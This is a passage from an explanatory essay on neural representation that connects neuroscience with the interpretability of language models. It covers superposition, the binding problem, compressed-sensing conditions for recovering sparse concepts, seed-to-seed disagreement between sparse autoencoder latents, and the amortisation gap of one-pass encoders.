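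A brain may also change the kind of code it uses during a task. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes prefrontal activity in monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Early activity represented the numbers in detail, along with their order. Later activity represented the decision in a few dimensions, regardless of the particular numbers, and this code generalized to new pairs.

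### From Smolensky's rule to superposition

Additive codes are better suited to this kind of generalisation. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defined what it means for a network to represent several things by superposition. As Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, restate his rule, the code for "A and B" is the sum of the codes for A and B:

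Ψ(A and B) = Ψ(A) + Ψ(B).

Klindt and colleagues tested the rule on a vision transformer, a network that processes images much as a language model processes text. They generated images of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, then compared the activation for the combined image with the sum of the activations for the other two. They repeated this with other pairs, including photographs of a dog and a cat. The sums resembled the combined activations more closely than the activations of the separate objects resembled each other. Adding the pixels gave no such advantage, so the additivity came from the network. The match was approximate, and the test used only ten examples.

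Smolensky's rule applies however much room the network has. Current work on language models uses "superposition" more narrowly, for the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can arise in very small networks. The input x is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of one concept. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector, and the network tries to recover the original:

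h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is a concept's direction, and Wᵀ computes how well h matches each direction. Training minimises the squared error, weighting errors on some concepts more than others.

How the network stores five concepts in two dimensions depends on how often the concepts occur. When all five are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and doesn't store the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

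The ReLU lets a network store two concepts in opposite directions. The network stores only the difference between their strengths, x₁ − x₂, and reads a positive result as the first concept and a negative result as the second. This fails only when both concepts are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the unexplained part of each concept's variance approaches zero as the concepts become rarer, whereas any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

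In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If the first concept is present at strength 1 and all directions have length one, the five scores are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The two scores of 0.31 are interference. Setting every entry of b to −0.31 removes them and leaves 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which is the right concept at a reduced strength. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, report that training several versions of this model produces a small negative b.

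If the first and third concepts are both present, though, they interfere with each other and their scores fall to 0.19. The score of the second concept, which lies between them, rises to 0.62. After the shift by b, the network's output contains only the second concept, which is absent from the input. This error resembles the "ghosts" in Földiák's comparison of codes. When each concept is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 8% of inputs. That figure rises to 81% if each is present half the time, and the pentagon would then be a poor way to store them.

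Elhage and colleagues stress that it is unclear how far these results apply to real networks. The toy model is also built with the structure it is used to explain, because its inputs are already separate sparse concepts and its only task is to copy them.

### Where the two kinds of mixing differ

Each of the two dimensions in the pentagon responds to several concepts, and its response to a combination is the sum of its responses to the parts, which Tye and colleagues define as linear mixed selectivity. Superposition saves dimensions but doesn't make the mouse's matching problem any easier, because the equation for R still holds for anything that only adds up the stored values. Nonlinear mixed selectivity uses extra dimensions and makes each combination available to a simple readout.

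A decoder designed for rare concepts can therefore often undo superposition, under conditions that mathematicians have worked out. Undoing nonlinear mixing in the same way could discard the result of a computation. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) draws a related distinction between superposition and composition, in which a code represents an item by its separate properties.

A polysemantic response doesn't reveal which kind of mixing produced it. Yan and Hayden's hippocampal neurons responded to several unrelated words, which would be compatible with either. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that varies two properties independently and includes the cases where both are present, as the monkeys' task did. For activations of a network, let h₀₀, h₁₀, h₀₁ and h₁₁ be the averages with neither property, one, the other, and both. The interaction is

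h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀.

If the properties only add up, this vector is zero. If it isn't, the network has responded to the combination as such.

Whether a neuron has pure or mixed selectivity depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Tye and colleagues discuss a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It has linear mixed selectivity if the variables are the two kinds of praise, and pure selectivity if the variable is praise in general. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about networks. A nonlinear code may become linear if "A and B together" counts as a concept of its own. The dispute is then about whether a list of concepts that includes such combinations is still short enough to be useful.

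Transformers probably mix in both ways. Each layer adds its results to a shared activation, which suits superposition, and the layer's MLP can compute combinations. Elhage and colleagues built toy networks that calculate absolute values while their inputs are in superposition. An absolute value would be enough for the mouse's task, since |C − S| is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Computing seems to need more room than storing. Shi and colleagues discuss a proof that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network able to compute every task needs wider layers than one that only stores the answers.

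### What an SAE makes of a combination

When variables interact, an SAE must either give their combination its own latent or spread the interaction over other latents and the reconstruction error. In the monkeys' task, the sparsest accurate solution would be 24 latents, one per condition, with one active at a time. Even if a researcher labeled them all correctly, the code would not show that 12 of them share a task or that six share a first object.

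This approach quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations. Tye and colleagues argue that brains avoid the problem because different situations require different mixtures. If the twenty variables belong to two separate tasks with ten each, 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 combinations are enough. An SAE with a limited dictionary would presumably have latents for common combinations and represent the rest by their parts.

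A sparsity penalty favours a separate latent for a common pair of features even when the model only adds them, as in the earlier example of latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". A latent for a combination therefore isn't evidence that the model itself mixes nonlinearly. If A and B have perpendicular directions of length one and are both present at strength 1, replacing their two separate latents with a single atom halfway between them lowers the total activity from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

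Latents for combinations occur in language models. Bricken and colleagues found some that responded to a particular word in a particular kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose. In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of a first one. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Its atom was at least partly a sum of more general directions, as expected from the calculation above. To show that a model has formed a combination nonlinearly, researchers would have to measure the interaction in its activations, because a latent's label isn't enough evidence.

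### The binding problem

An additive code has a more basic limitation when two objects appear together. If the code for a blue triangle is the code for blue plus the code for triangle, then "a blue triangle and a red square" becomes

blue + triangle + red + square,

and so does "a blue square and a red triangle". The sum records which properties are present but not which belong together. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. It affects Klindt and colleagues' own example, because they also found that the direction for "pink" was roughly the same for balls and elephants. If their rules held exactly, an elephant with a pink ball would have the same activation as a pink elephant with a ball. A real network can only tell these images apart to the extent that it breaks the rules.

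Units for whole combinations, such as "blue triangle", would solve the problem, but 50 colours and 50 shapes would need 2,500 of them. Smolensky proposed a systematic version of this solution, the tensor product. It represents a pair by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let blue be (1, 0), red (0, 1), triangle (1, 0) and square (0, 1). Writing colours as rows and shapes as columns, the two scenes become

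| | Blue triangle, red square | Blue square, red triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Blue row | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Red row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

To find the shape of the blue object, a network multiplies the table by the vector for blue. In the first scene this returns (1, 0), the vector for triangle. The answer is exact if the colour vectors are perpendicular, and otherwise includes some interference from the other object.

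Smolensky's solution uses both kinds of mixing. Each entry in the table is the product of a colour value and a shape value, so a unit that represented an entry would have nonlinear mixed selectivity. The code for the whole scene is the sum of the codes for the two objects, as the additive rule requires. The drawback is that the table can be large. If the colour and shape vectors have 50 numbers each, it needs 2,500 entries.

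### Binding in language models

A transformer can avoid part of the problem because it has a separate activation for each token. The activation at "triangle" can include "blue" while the one at "square" includes "red". But to answer a later question about the square's colour, the model still needs to find the right token.

In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt investigated this with short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found evidence that the model marks each pair by adding vectors that work as labels. Roughly,

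activation at the kth name = name + bₖ

activation at the kth country = country + cₖ,

where bₖ and cₖ don't depend on which name or country it is. The model answers a question about Alice by looking for the country whose label corresponds to hers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences between labels by averaging over many texts. When they used these differences to exchange the labels of the two countries, the model answered as if Alice lived in Thailand. This is strong evidence that the labels do the binding, at least in short, regular texts.

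In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found that labels based on position become unreliable in the middle of longer lists. The models they studied also used the content of the paired item and a more direct pointer to the answer. Binding vectors are therefore only part of the mechanism. None of these results suggests that language models build full tensor products.

*Relational Composition* (2024) points out that such a vector refers to something without describing it, and so may correspond to no property of the input. An SAE could learn a latent for b₂, which would be active for Bob in one text and for a different name in another. A researcher who looked for what these texts had in common might dismiss the latent as uninterpretable. If the SAE had no such latent, b₂ would end up in the reconstruction error. Either way, a list of the named concepts active anywhere in the text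 would contain Alice, Bob, France and Thailand, regardless of who lived in which country.

In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt recovered some of the missing information. They trained probes to recognise names and properties, then matched names to properties by comparing the tokens' activations within a small set of directions that carry the binding. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method recovers who has which job. It also worked on texts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish, but the researchers had to specify in advance which names and properties could occur.

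## When separate concepts can be recovered from a mixed code

Unlike the probes that recovered who had which job, an SAE gets no list of possible concepts in advance. It has to find each concept's direction and strength from the activations alone, and there may be far more directions than dimensions. Mathematicians first worked on an easier version of this problem, in which the directions are known and only the strengths must be found.

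### Many unknowns from few measurements

Suppose that K out of N possible items are present, and an instrument takes M measurements, each a different weighted sum of the items' strengths. In the notation used for SAEs, x = Dz, where x has M entries and z has N. If N is larger than M, infinitely many codes z give the same x, but usually very few of them are sparse. Compressed sensing, a field that grew out of work by David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès and others around 2006, studies when a solver can find the sparse one. If the weights are well spread, as random weights are, it almost always can when

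M > C · K log(N/K),

where C is a constant.

If 50 of a million possible items are present, N/K is 20,000, its natural logarithm is 9.9, and 50 × 9.9 is about 495. With random weights and an L1 penalty, the constant that multiplies this figure is roughly 2, so about 990 measurements are enough for a million unknowns. The number of measurements needed depends much more on how many concepts occur together than on how many are possible. Doubling the number of possible items raises the 495 to only 530, while doubling the number present raises it to 921.

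By this formula, the 2,304 numbers in an activation of Gemma 2 2B could hold about 130 active concepts out of a million. In the GPT-2 example from the discussion of description length, if the SAE's 25,000 latents were the model's concepts and 65 were active per token, the formula would require about 774 dimensions, slightly more than GPT-2's 768.

A sparse code with K active items is unique if no combination of 2K or fewer dictionary atoms cancels out. If two different codes with K active items gave the same measurements, subtracting one from the other would leave a code with at most 2K active items whose measurements are all zero, so the atoms for those items would cancel out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that can cancel out, so the condition is that the spark is greater than 2K.

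Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem by storing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so the spark is 3, which guarantees a unique code only for one colour at a time. For example, dark red (red at 1/3) has the same vector as salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3 each). But if strengths can't be negative, every mixture of at most two colours has its own vector. SAE latents can't be negative either, which makes the SAE's task easier in the same way.

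In 2012, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky reviewed how this mathematics might apply to brains. One possible use is communication between regions. A region often has many more neurons than outgoing fibres, but if few of its neurons are active at once, the fibres can carry mixtures of their signals without losing information. With the numbers above, about a thousand fibres could serve a million neurons. The receiving region would then have to separate the signals without information about how they were mixed.

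### When the dictionary is unknown

An SAE is in the same position as the receiving region. In 2015, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed when the data alone determine the dictionary. Suppose the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the data contain enough examples of enough different combinations of active items. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the data exactly, with at most K active items each time, must be the true one, except that its atoms may have a different order and different lengths. Neither changes what the atoms represent.

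This result applies to any algorithm that meets the conditions, but an SAE never reproduces its data exactly, and nobody knows how many atoms a language model has or how many are active at a time. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, relax the requirement to know these numbers. They assume that a language model's representations are exact sums of at most K atoms, and that every combination of K concepts occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe all the representations exactly with fewer than K active atoms at a time. A dictionary with fewer atoms in total than the assumed one can describe them exactly only if it sometimes uses at least 2K atoms at a time.

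They compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a pavement every day might save a word by replacing "tree" and "pavement" with a single word. But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to add a word meaning "without pavement", so they would still need two words. The argument depends on trees sometimes appearing alone, since no method can separate two concepts that always occur together.

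### An argument in three steps

These theorems assume that activations are sums of atoms, but they don't explain why a trained network would produce such sums. Klindt and colleagues combined the theorems with a result about training into a complete argument that sparse coding can find concepts. First, a network trained to classify its inputs learns a linear representation of the source variables behind them. Second, sparse coding separates these variables. Third, researchers use interpretability scores to check whether the separation worked, because nobody can observe the true source variables of real data.

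The first step relies on a 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues, which assumes that some function turns the source variables into the data without losing any of them. This is an idealisation, because in a photograph where an elephant completely hides a ball, the ball is lost. The theorem also assumes that the network has exactly as many dimensions as there are source variables. Sparse coding is needed mainly when there are fewer dimensions than source variables, so the first two steps, in their strict forms, describe different networks. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

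The second step needs sources sparse enough to satisfy the compressed-sensing bound. Klindt and colleagues plotted this bound for the dimensions of several real models, including a 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, but they left out the constant, so the plots show only roughly how sparse the concepts would have to be. The plots don't show whether the concepts are that sparse. The bound also applies to a solver that searches for the best code, and an SAE's one-pass encoder can do worse.

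The premise of the third step is that true source variables are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. This is plausible for a sum such as "elephant plus ball", which is high for either object. It is less plausible for a combination that has its own name. For example, an SAE latent for Albert Einstein may be as easy to label as one for scientists. Interpretability scores also depend on context. Klindt and colleagues give the example of picking the odd one out of "apple", "orange" and "android". The answer is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. High scores can also come from the text itself, as Heap and colleagues found using transformers with random weights, so a high score can't confirm that the first two steps succeeded.

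### Enough dimensions or too few

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, close the gap between the first two steps by counting dimensions differently. In their model, the true probability of each label y depends on n source variables z through

p(y | z) = softmax(W\*z),

where W\* gives each label a score that is a weighted sum of the source variables, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The network computes m numbers h(z) from the input and predicts softmax(Uh(z)), where U is a matrix that it learns. What matters is the rank of W\*, written n′, which is the number of independent combinations of source variables that affect the labels. It can be much smaller than n.

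If m is at least n′, the network can predict the label probabilities perfectly. Zhou and Klindt prove that when it does, the part of h(z) that U reads must be linear in the source variables. This is because the logarithm of the ratio of two labels' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. Suppose the correct difference for "cat" and "dog" is 3z₁, and the network has a single unit whose weights for the two labels differ by 2. The unit's value must then be 1.5z₁, however complicated the computation that produces it. With more units and labels, the same reasoning applies to all pairs of labels together. Any information in the network that U does not read need not be linear.

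If m is smaller than n′, perfect prediction is impossible, and Zhou and Klindt prove that the best network is nonlinear in the source variables, except in special cases. In simulations with n′ = 8, they compared linear and nonlinear encoders with 2 to 10 output units. The nonlinear encoders predicted better with fewer than eight units, but their advantage shrank as the number approached eight. With eight or more units, the two predicted equally well.

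A network can thus be linear and still have fewer dimensions than there are source variables, as long as the labels depend on few enough combinations of those variables. If the source variables are also sparse and these combinations satisfy the spark condition, the network's code also satisfies it, and sparse coding can in principle recover every source variable.

To test this, Zhou and Klindt simulated 16 source variables that affected 64 labels through eight combinations, with one, two or three variables active at a time. A solver for sparse codes recovered the variables almost perfectly when the dictionary was known. A dense linear decoder explained only about half of their variance, as expected when 16 variables share eight dimensions. When the algorithm also had to learn the dictionary, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable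 and clearly lower with two or three.

The spark condition held in all three cases, so the sparse code was unique, and the results with the known dictionary show that a solver could feasibly find it. The difficulty must therefore have come from learning the dictionary. Even with perfectly sparse data, only 16 variables and an iterative solver, the learned code did not exactly match the true one.

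### Whether a language model has enough dimensions

The final step of a language model has the form the theorem requires. The model multiplies the last activation by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, then applies softmax to get next-token probabilities. For the theorem to apply to real text, the activation would also need at least n′ dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so n′ could be over a hundred times the number of dimensions. The true value of n′ is unknown, and Zhou and Klindt did not try to estimate it.

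Small models probably fail the condition, though the evidence is indirect. In 2018, Zhilin Yang and colleagues argued that next-token probabilities depend on context in too many ways for a single softmax over a few hundred dimensions to capture, a problem they called the softmax bottleneck. Their models predicted text better when they mixed the outputs of several softmaxes, which removes the limit on rank. In 2024, Nathan Godey and colleagues linked the same problem to a decline in performance late in training in some small language models, mainly ones with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions. Larger models may come closer to meeting the condition, but a language with 256,000 tokens and endless contexts is unlikely to have an exact rank of only a few thousand.

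Failing the condition may not matter much in practice. The theorem shows that the best code is nonlinear when there are too few dimensions, but it doesn't quantify the nonlinearity. If the missing combinations have only small effects on the next token, a nearly linear code could still be close to the best. To find out, researchers would have to measure how far activations depart from additivity, for example with the interaction test for pairs of properties.

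A more serious problem is that the theorem about sparse recovery places the compression in the labels, which depend on only n′ combinations of the source variables. For a language model, this would mean that the text people write depends on concepts only through a few thousand mixtures, and that these mixtures happen to preserve every sparse combination. In the usual account of superposition, the text depends on many concepts separately, and the network compresses them because it has too few dimensions. In that case, the theorem predicts distortion.

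The result also applies only to the layer that feeds into the softmax. Researchers usually train SAEs on middle layers, whose output passes through more nonlinear layers before the model makes a prediction, so accurate predictions constrain those middle layers much less.

### Why a unit might carry only one variable

The individual units of a linear code may not represent individual variables. If h(z) = Az, any invertible A would preserve all the information, and most choices of A mix every variable into every unit. In 2022, James Whittington, Will Dorrell, Surya Ganguli and Timothy Behrens proved that two biological constraints, nonnegative firing rates and the energy used by activity and connections, favour separate units for separate variables.

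The effect shows up with two independent variables, a and b, each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Two units dedicated to them could have the values a + 1 and b + 1, where the added 1 keeps them from going negative. Their total energy, measured as mean squared activity, is about 2.67. Two mixed units could carry the same information as (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. These can go as low as −√2, so each needs a larger offset of √2, which raises the total energy to about 4.67.

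This advantage depends on extreme values of a and b sometimes occurring together. If a and b are instead spread evenly over the combinations where |a| + |b| is at most 1, the energy is 2.33 for the dedicated units and only 1.33 for the mixed units. Whittington and colleagues therefore used their theory to explain both why the brain has separate cell types and why some neurons mix variables that are entangled in the task.

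Zhou and Klindt derive a stricter result for networks trained to classify. They assume that the source variables are never negative, that each label determines their average levels, and that the network has exactly n = n′ units, whose activity is never negative. Under these assumptions, among networks that predict perfectly and have the same total variability within labels, the one with the lowest mean squared activity represents exactly one source variable in each unit. A unit that added two variables would have a higher average, and so a higher mean squared activity, for the same variability.

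They offer this as a possible explanation for grandmother cells. But a code with exactly as many units as variables would have one cell for each concept, whereas estimates from the medial temporal lobe suggest that millions of cells respond to a given person. The condition fits transformers even less well, since the activations between layers can be negative and presumably represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

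The simulations show that the theoretical optimum can be hard to reach. With five source variables and 100 labels, only three of ten networks achieved an average correlation of 0.90 between units and variables within a million training steps. All ten did so with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With weight decay, even networks whose units could go negative reached 0.97. But when each source variable was equally likely to be positive or negative, the correlation dropped to 0.05. In these simulations, having nonnegative variables mattered much more than having nonnegative units.

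If two systems both recover the true variables, an easily interpreted unit in one should have a counterpart in the other. Zhou and Klindt tested this on recordings of inferotemporal cortex responses to 3,200 natural images in two macaques, with 58 neurons from one animal and 110 from the other. For each neuron, they calculated an interpretability score and its strongest correlation with any neuron in the other animal. The correlation between these two measures was r = 0.158 (p = 0.099) across the 110 neurons and r = 0.135 (p = 0.31) across the 58. Neither result is significant at the 5% level, and each accounts for under 3% of the variance.

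The correlations were positive in all 12 directed comparisons between four vision networks and positive but weaker among three language models. The macaque brain recordings are compatible with the theory but provide little support for it, because noise could produce the same pattern without any recovery of source variables. A neuron with unreliable responses would be hard to interpret and would also correlate poorly with everything else.

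### Sparse codes from noise

Researchers usually explain sparse activity in brains as a way to save energy, but an artificial network doesn't use energy for each spike. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer, Olshausen and colleagues (2023) found another cause that applies to both. When they added random noise to networks' inputs during training, the hidden units became sparse without any penalty on their activity.

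Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), describes three pressures that noise adds to training. A unit should respond to a specific pattern that stands out from the noise. It should stay well below its threshold most of the time, so that noise doesn't switch it on. When it switches on, its input should be far enough above the threshold that noise can't switch it off. In networks with 10,000 hidden units trained on small colour photographs, more noise led to fewer active units. With strong noise, many units had oriented filters like those of simple cells in V1, while others responded to a spot with contrasting surroundings. The networks stayed sparse after the noise was gradually removed.

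This is a third way to get edge-like filters, besides sparseness and statistical independence. It doesn't guarantee one concept per unit, since Anthropic's small language models were polysemantic even with sparse activity.

### Different seeds, different latents

The uniqueness theorems suggest that two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same atoms, up to order, even if their weights start from different random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

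To compare two SAEs, they paired each latent in one with a different latent in the other, using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the atoms. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of up to about 46° between the directions, but random directions in hundreds of dimensions would almost never pass.

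The share of latents that SAEs had in common varied with their design and size. SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them, while SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Overlap fell as the number of latents or the number active at once increased, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier researchers had found over 90% overlap between small SAEs trained on GPT-2.

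Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear and accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trained only one SAE could easily miss a concept like this. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

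### Why the runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which is non-convex, so training can settle on many different solutions that no small change would improve. On this explanation, a unique best dictionary might exist, but individual runs fail to reach it. The simulation with 16 source variables shows that this can happen even in easy cases, because learning only approximated the right answer even though that answer was unique.

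Too little data can have a similar effect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, only 2% of latents had a close match in the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million preserved the model's predictions nearly as well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found reproducible latents. The researchers also prove that two runs with the same settings will come to agree as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and that solution is unique.

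Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a more optimistic explanation. If a model has far more concepts than an SAE has latents, the SAE has to leave most of them out, but they prove that a nearly optimal SAE with the right sparsity still recovers the most common ones. The proof covers only concepts that occur more often, by some constant factor, than all the concepts too rare to get a latent combined. This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the ith most common concept falls as 1/i², an SAE with 4,096 latents is certain to recover only about the first 64, give or take a constant factor. They found much better recovery in simulations.

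They tested the idea on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, and common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of latents matched, while at most 15% of principal components did. This counts against the view that latents are arbitrary.

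This result is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's findings. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 atoms, only 2% of the largest dictionary, so it leaves open how reproducible the other 98% are. The rates for different collections of text are also close to those that Paulo and Belrose found for different seeds. The unshared latents were generally the rarer ones, but Paulo and Belrose also found some that were active more often than many shared ones, which suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation.

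Training more SAEs is another way to test whether each run learns part of the same list of rare concepts. If so, every latent should eventually turn up in another run. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. As SAEs were added, the best-fitting curve for the unmatched share levelled off above zero. Nine runs are too few to be sure of the limit, but the curve suggests that some latents don't correspond to anything on a shared list.

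Those latents may have no unique solution. Suppose that part of the activation varies within a plane and points in every direction equally often. Any set of atoms in that plane could then be rotated without making the code worse, and each run would settle on a different rotation. Ghosh and colleagues summarise a study by Gerasimov and colleagues that found evidence for this. The latents that changed from seed to seed contributed little to reconstruction, but they clustered in small subspaces that recurred across seeds.

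These explanations call for different remedies. Better training or more data would help if a unique dictionary exists, and larger dictionaries would help if the SAEs are too small. Neither would help with a plane that has no preferred axes, which researchers should describe as a whole. Until it is clear which explanation applies to a given latent, researchers should check that the latent reappears with another seed before presenting it as one of the model's concepts. When the aim is only to discover new concepts, disagreement between SAEs can be useful, because a second SAE may find some that the first missed.

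## Competition between units: what a one-pass encoder leaves out

An SAE can identify the wrong concepts in an activation even if every atom in its dictionary is correct. The encoder scores each latent separately, so a latent whose concept is absent can still score high if its atom resembles those of two concepts that are present. It can even outscore the latent for one of those two concepts. The cortical model avoids this error because overlapping units compete to explain the input.

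### Units that inhibit each other

In 2008, Christopher Rozell, Don Johnson, Richard Baraniuk and Olshausen described a network that finds sparse codes through such competition, the locally competitive algorithm. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's voltage, and an output zᵢ, comparable to its firing rate. For atoms of length one and outputs that can't be negative, the rule is

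τ × (rate of change of uᵢ) = dᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ

zᵢ = max(uᵢ − λ/2, 0).

The dot product dᵢ·x measures how well the unit's atom matches the input. The term −uᵢ is a leak that pulls the state back to zero, and τ sets how fast the state changes. The sum is lateral inhibition. Each active unit j inhibits unit i in proportion to j's output and the overlap between their atoms, so units with atoms at right angles do not inhibit each other. Once the states stop changing, the outputs are the code with the lowest squared error plus L1 penalty.

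Suppose the dictionary contains a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), c = (0.48, 0.48, 0.734) and d = (0, 0, 1), and the input is a + 0.5b, or (1, 0.5, 0).

| Atom | Dot product with the input | Inhibition from a and b | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.72 | 0.48 + 0.24 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A TopK SAE with k = 2 whose encoder rows equal its atoms would pick a and c, because c's activation (0.72) is higher than b's (0.5). Its reconstruction is about (1.35, 0.35, 0.53), with a squared error of 0.42, although a and b together would reproduce the input exactly. With inhibition, a and b account for all of the input that had activated c, so c's activation drops to zero.

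This takes time, because a and b can't inhibit c until they are active. With λ = 0.2 and steps of τ/5, c's output climbs to about 0.27 and then declines, reaching zero after about 60 steps. With the usual shrinkage, a settles at 0.9 and b at 0.4.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the same settled state from the mathematical conditions for an optimal sparse code. If all atoms are at right angles, the inhibition terms vanish and a single pass is enough. Atoms that never overlap positively would at least prevent false alarms like c's, but a space can hold at most twice as many of them as it has dimensions. The limit for Gemma 2 2B is 4,608 atoms, and its SAEs often have 16,384 or more.

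### Competition in visual cortex

Such a network would produce the pattern Vinje and Gallant recorded, in which responses became sparser as more of a scene was visible. In 2013, Mengchen Zhu and Rozell simulated the algorithm with atoms learned from natural images and reproduced several known effects of this type, including end-stopping, in which a neuron responds less to a line once the line extends beyond the neuron's receptive field. Other models explain many of the same effects by dividing each neuron's response by the summed activity of its neighbours, whatever their preferences, so these effects alone don't show that inhibition depends on overlap.

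Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey tested that directly in 2019. They used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake mice and measured the effect on nearby neurons. On average the neighbours became less active, and those with preferences similar to the stimulated neuron's were suppressed more than those with different preferences. Exciting one neuron reduced the population's response to that neuron's preferred stimulus by about 2%. Since excitatory neurons can't inhibit others directly, the effect presumably passed through inhibitory cells.

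In the same year, however, James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues stimulated small groups of neurons that preferred the same orientation, and other neurons with that preference became active too. So similar neurons also activate each other, at least when several fire together. The locally competitive algorithm is therefore a simplification, because competition between overlapping units is only part of what the connections in the mouse cortex do.

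### The amortisation gap

A computer can solve for the same code by repeating the update

z ← max(z + s(Dᵀ(x − Dz) − λ/2), 0),

where s is a step size. If z starts at zero and s is 1, the first update gives max(Dᵀx − λ/2, 0), which is exactly a ReLU encoder with the atoms as its rows and −λ/2 as its bias. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained networks to imitate a few updates of such a solver, with learned weights in place of Dᵀ. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that a standard SAE has the form of the shortest network of this kind. An SAE thus stops where inhibition would begin.

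Training the encoder on many inputs spreads the computation needed for inference over all of them, which is why this is called amortised inference. The amortisation gap measures how much accuracy this loses. For a given dictionary, it is the loss of the encoder's code minus the loss of the best code. In the example, the first update returns (0.9, 0.4, 0.62, 0), with a loss of 0.67. The settled code (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.28, so the gap is 0.39.

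An encoder can learn weights that differ from the atoms, which can shrink the gap. But O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that learning different weights can't eliminate it. Their theorem concerns N source variables, of which at most K are active at once, where K is at least 2. A linear map compresses these variables into M dimensions, fewer than N but enough for a solver to recover every code. An encoder that applies one linear map and then a nonlinear function to each score must still get some codes wrong.

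The proof works by counting dimensions. Suppose the latent for source 1 always had the right value. When sources 1 and 2 are both active, a change in source 2 must leave that latent unchanged, so its encoder row must be orthogonal to atom 2, and likewise to every other atom. If this held for all latents, each row would respond to its own atom alone, and the N scores could vary independently. But the encoder computes all the scores from M numbers, so at most M of them can vary independently. The nonlinear function doesn't help, because it is applied to each score separately.

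O'Neill and colleagues also trained encoders on artificial data with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and 3 active sources at a time. Encoders with extra layers predicted the true codes better than the SAE's single layer did, with a modest increase in computation. They also found that more complex encoders produced more interpretable latents on GPT-2 activations. These encoders are still amortised, since they compute the code in one pass, so the theorem is more an argument against using a single layer than against amortisation.

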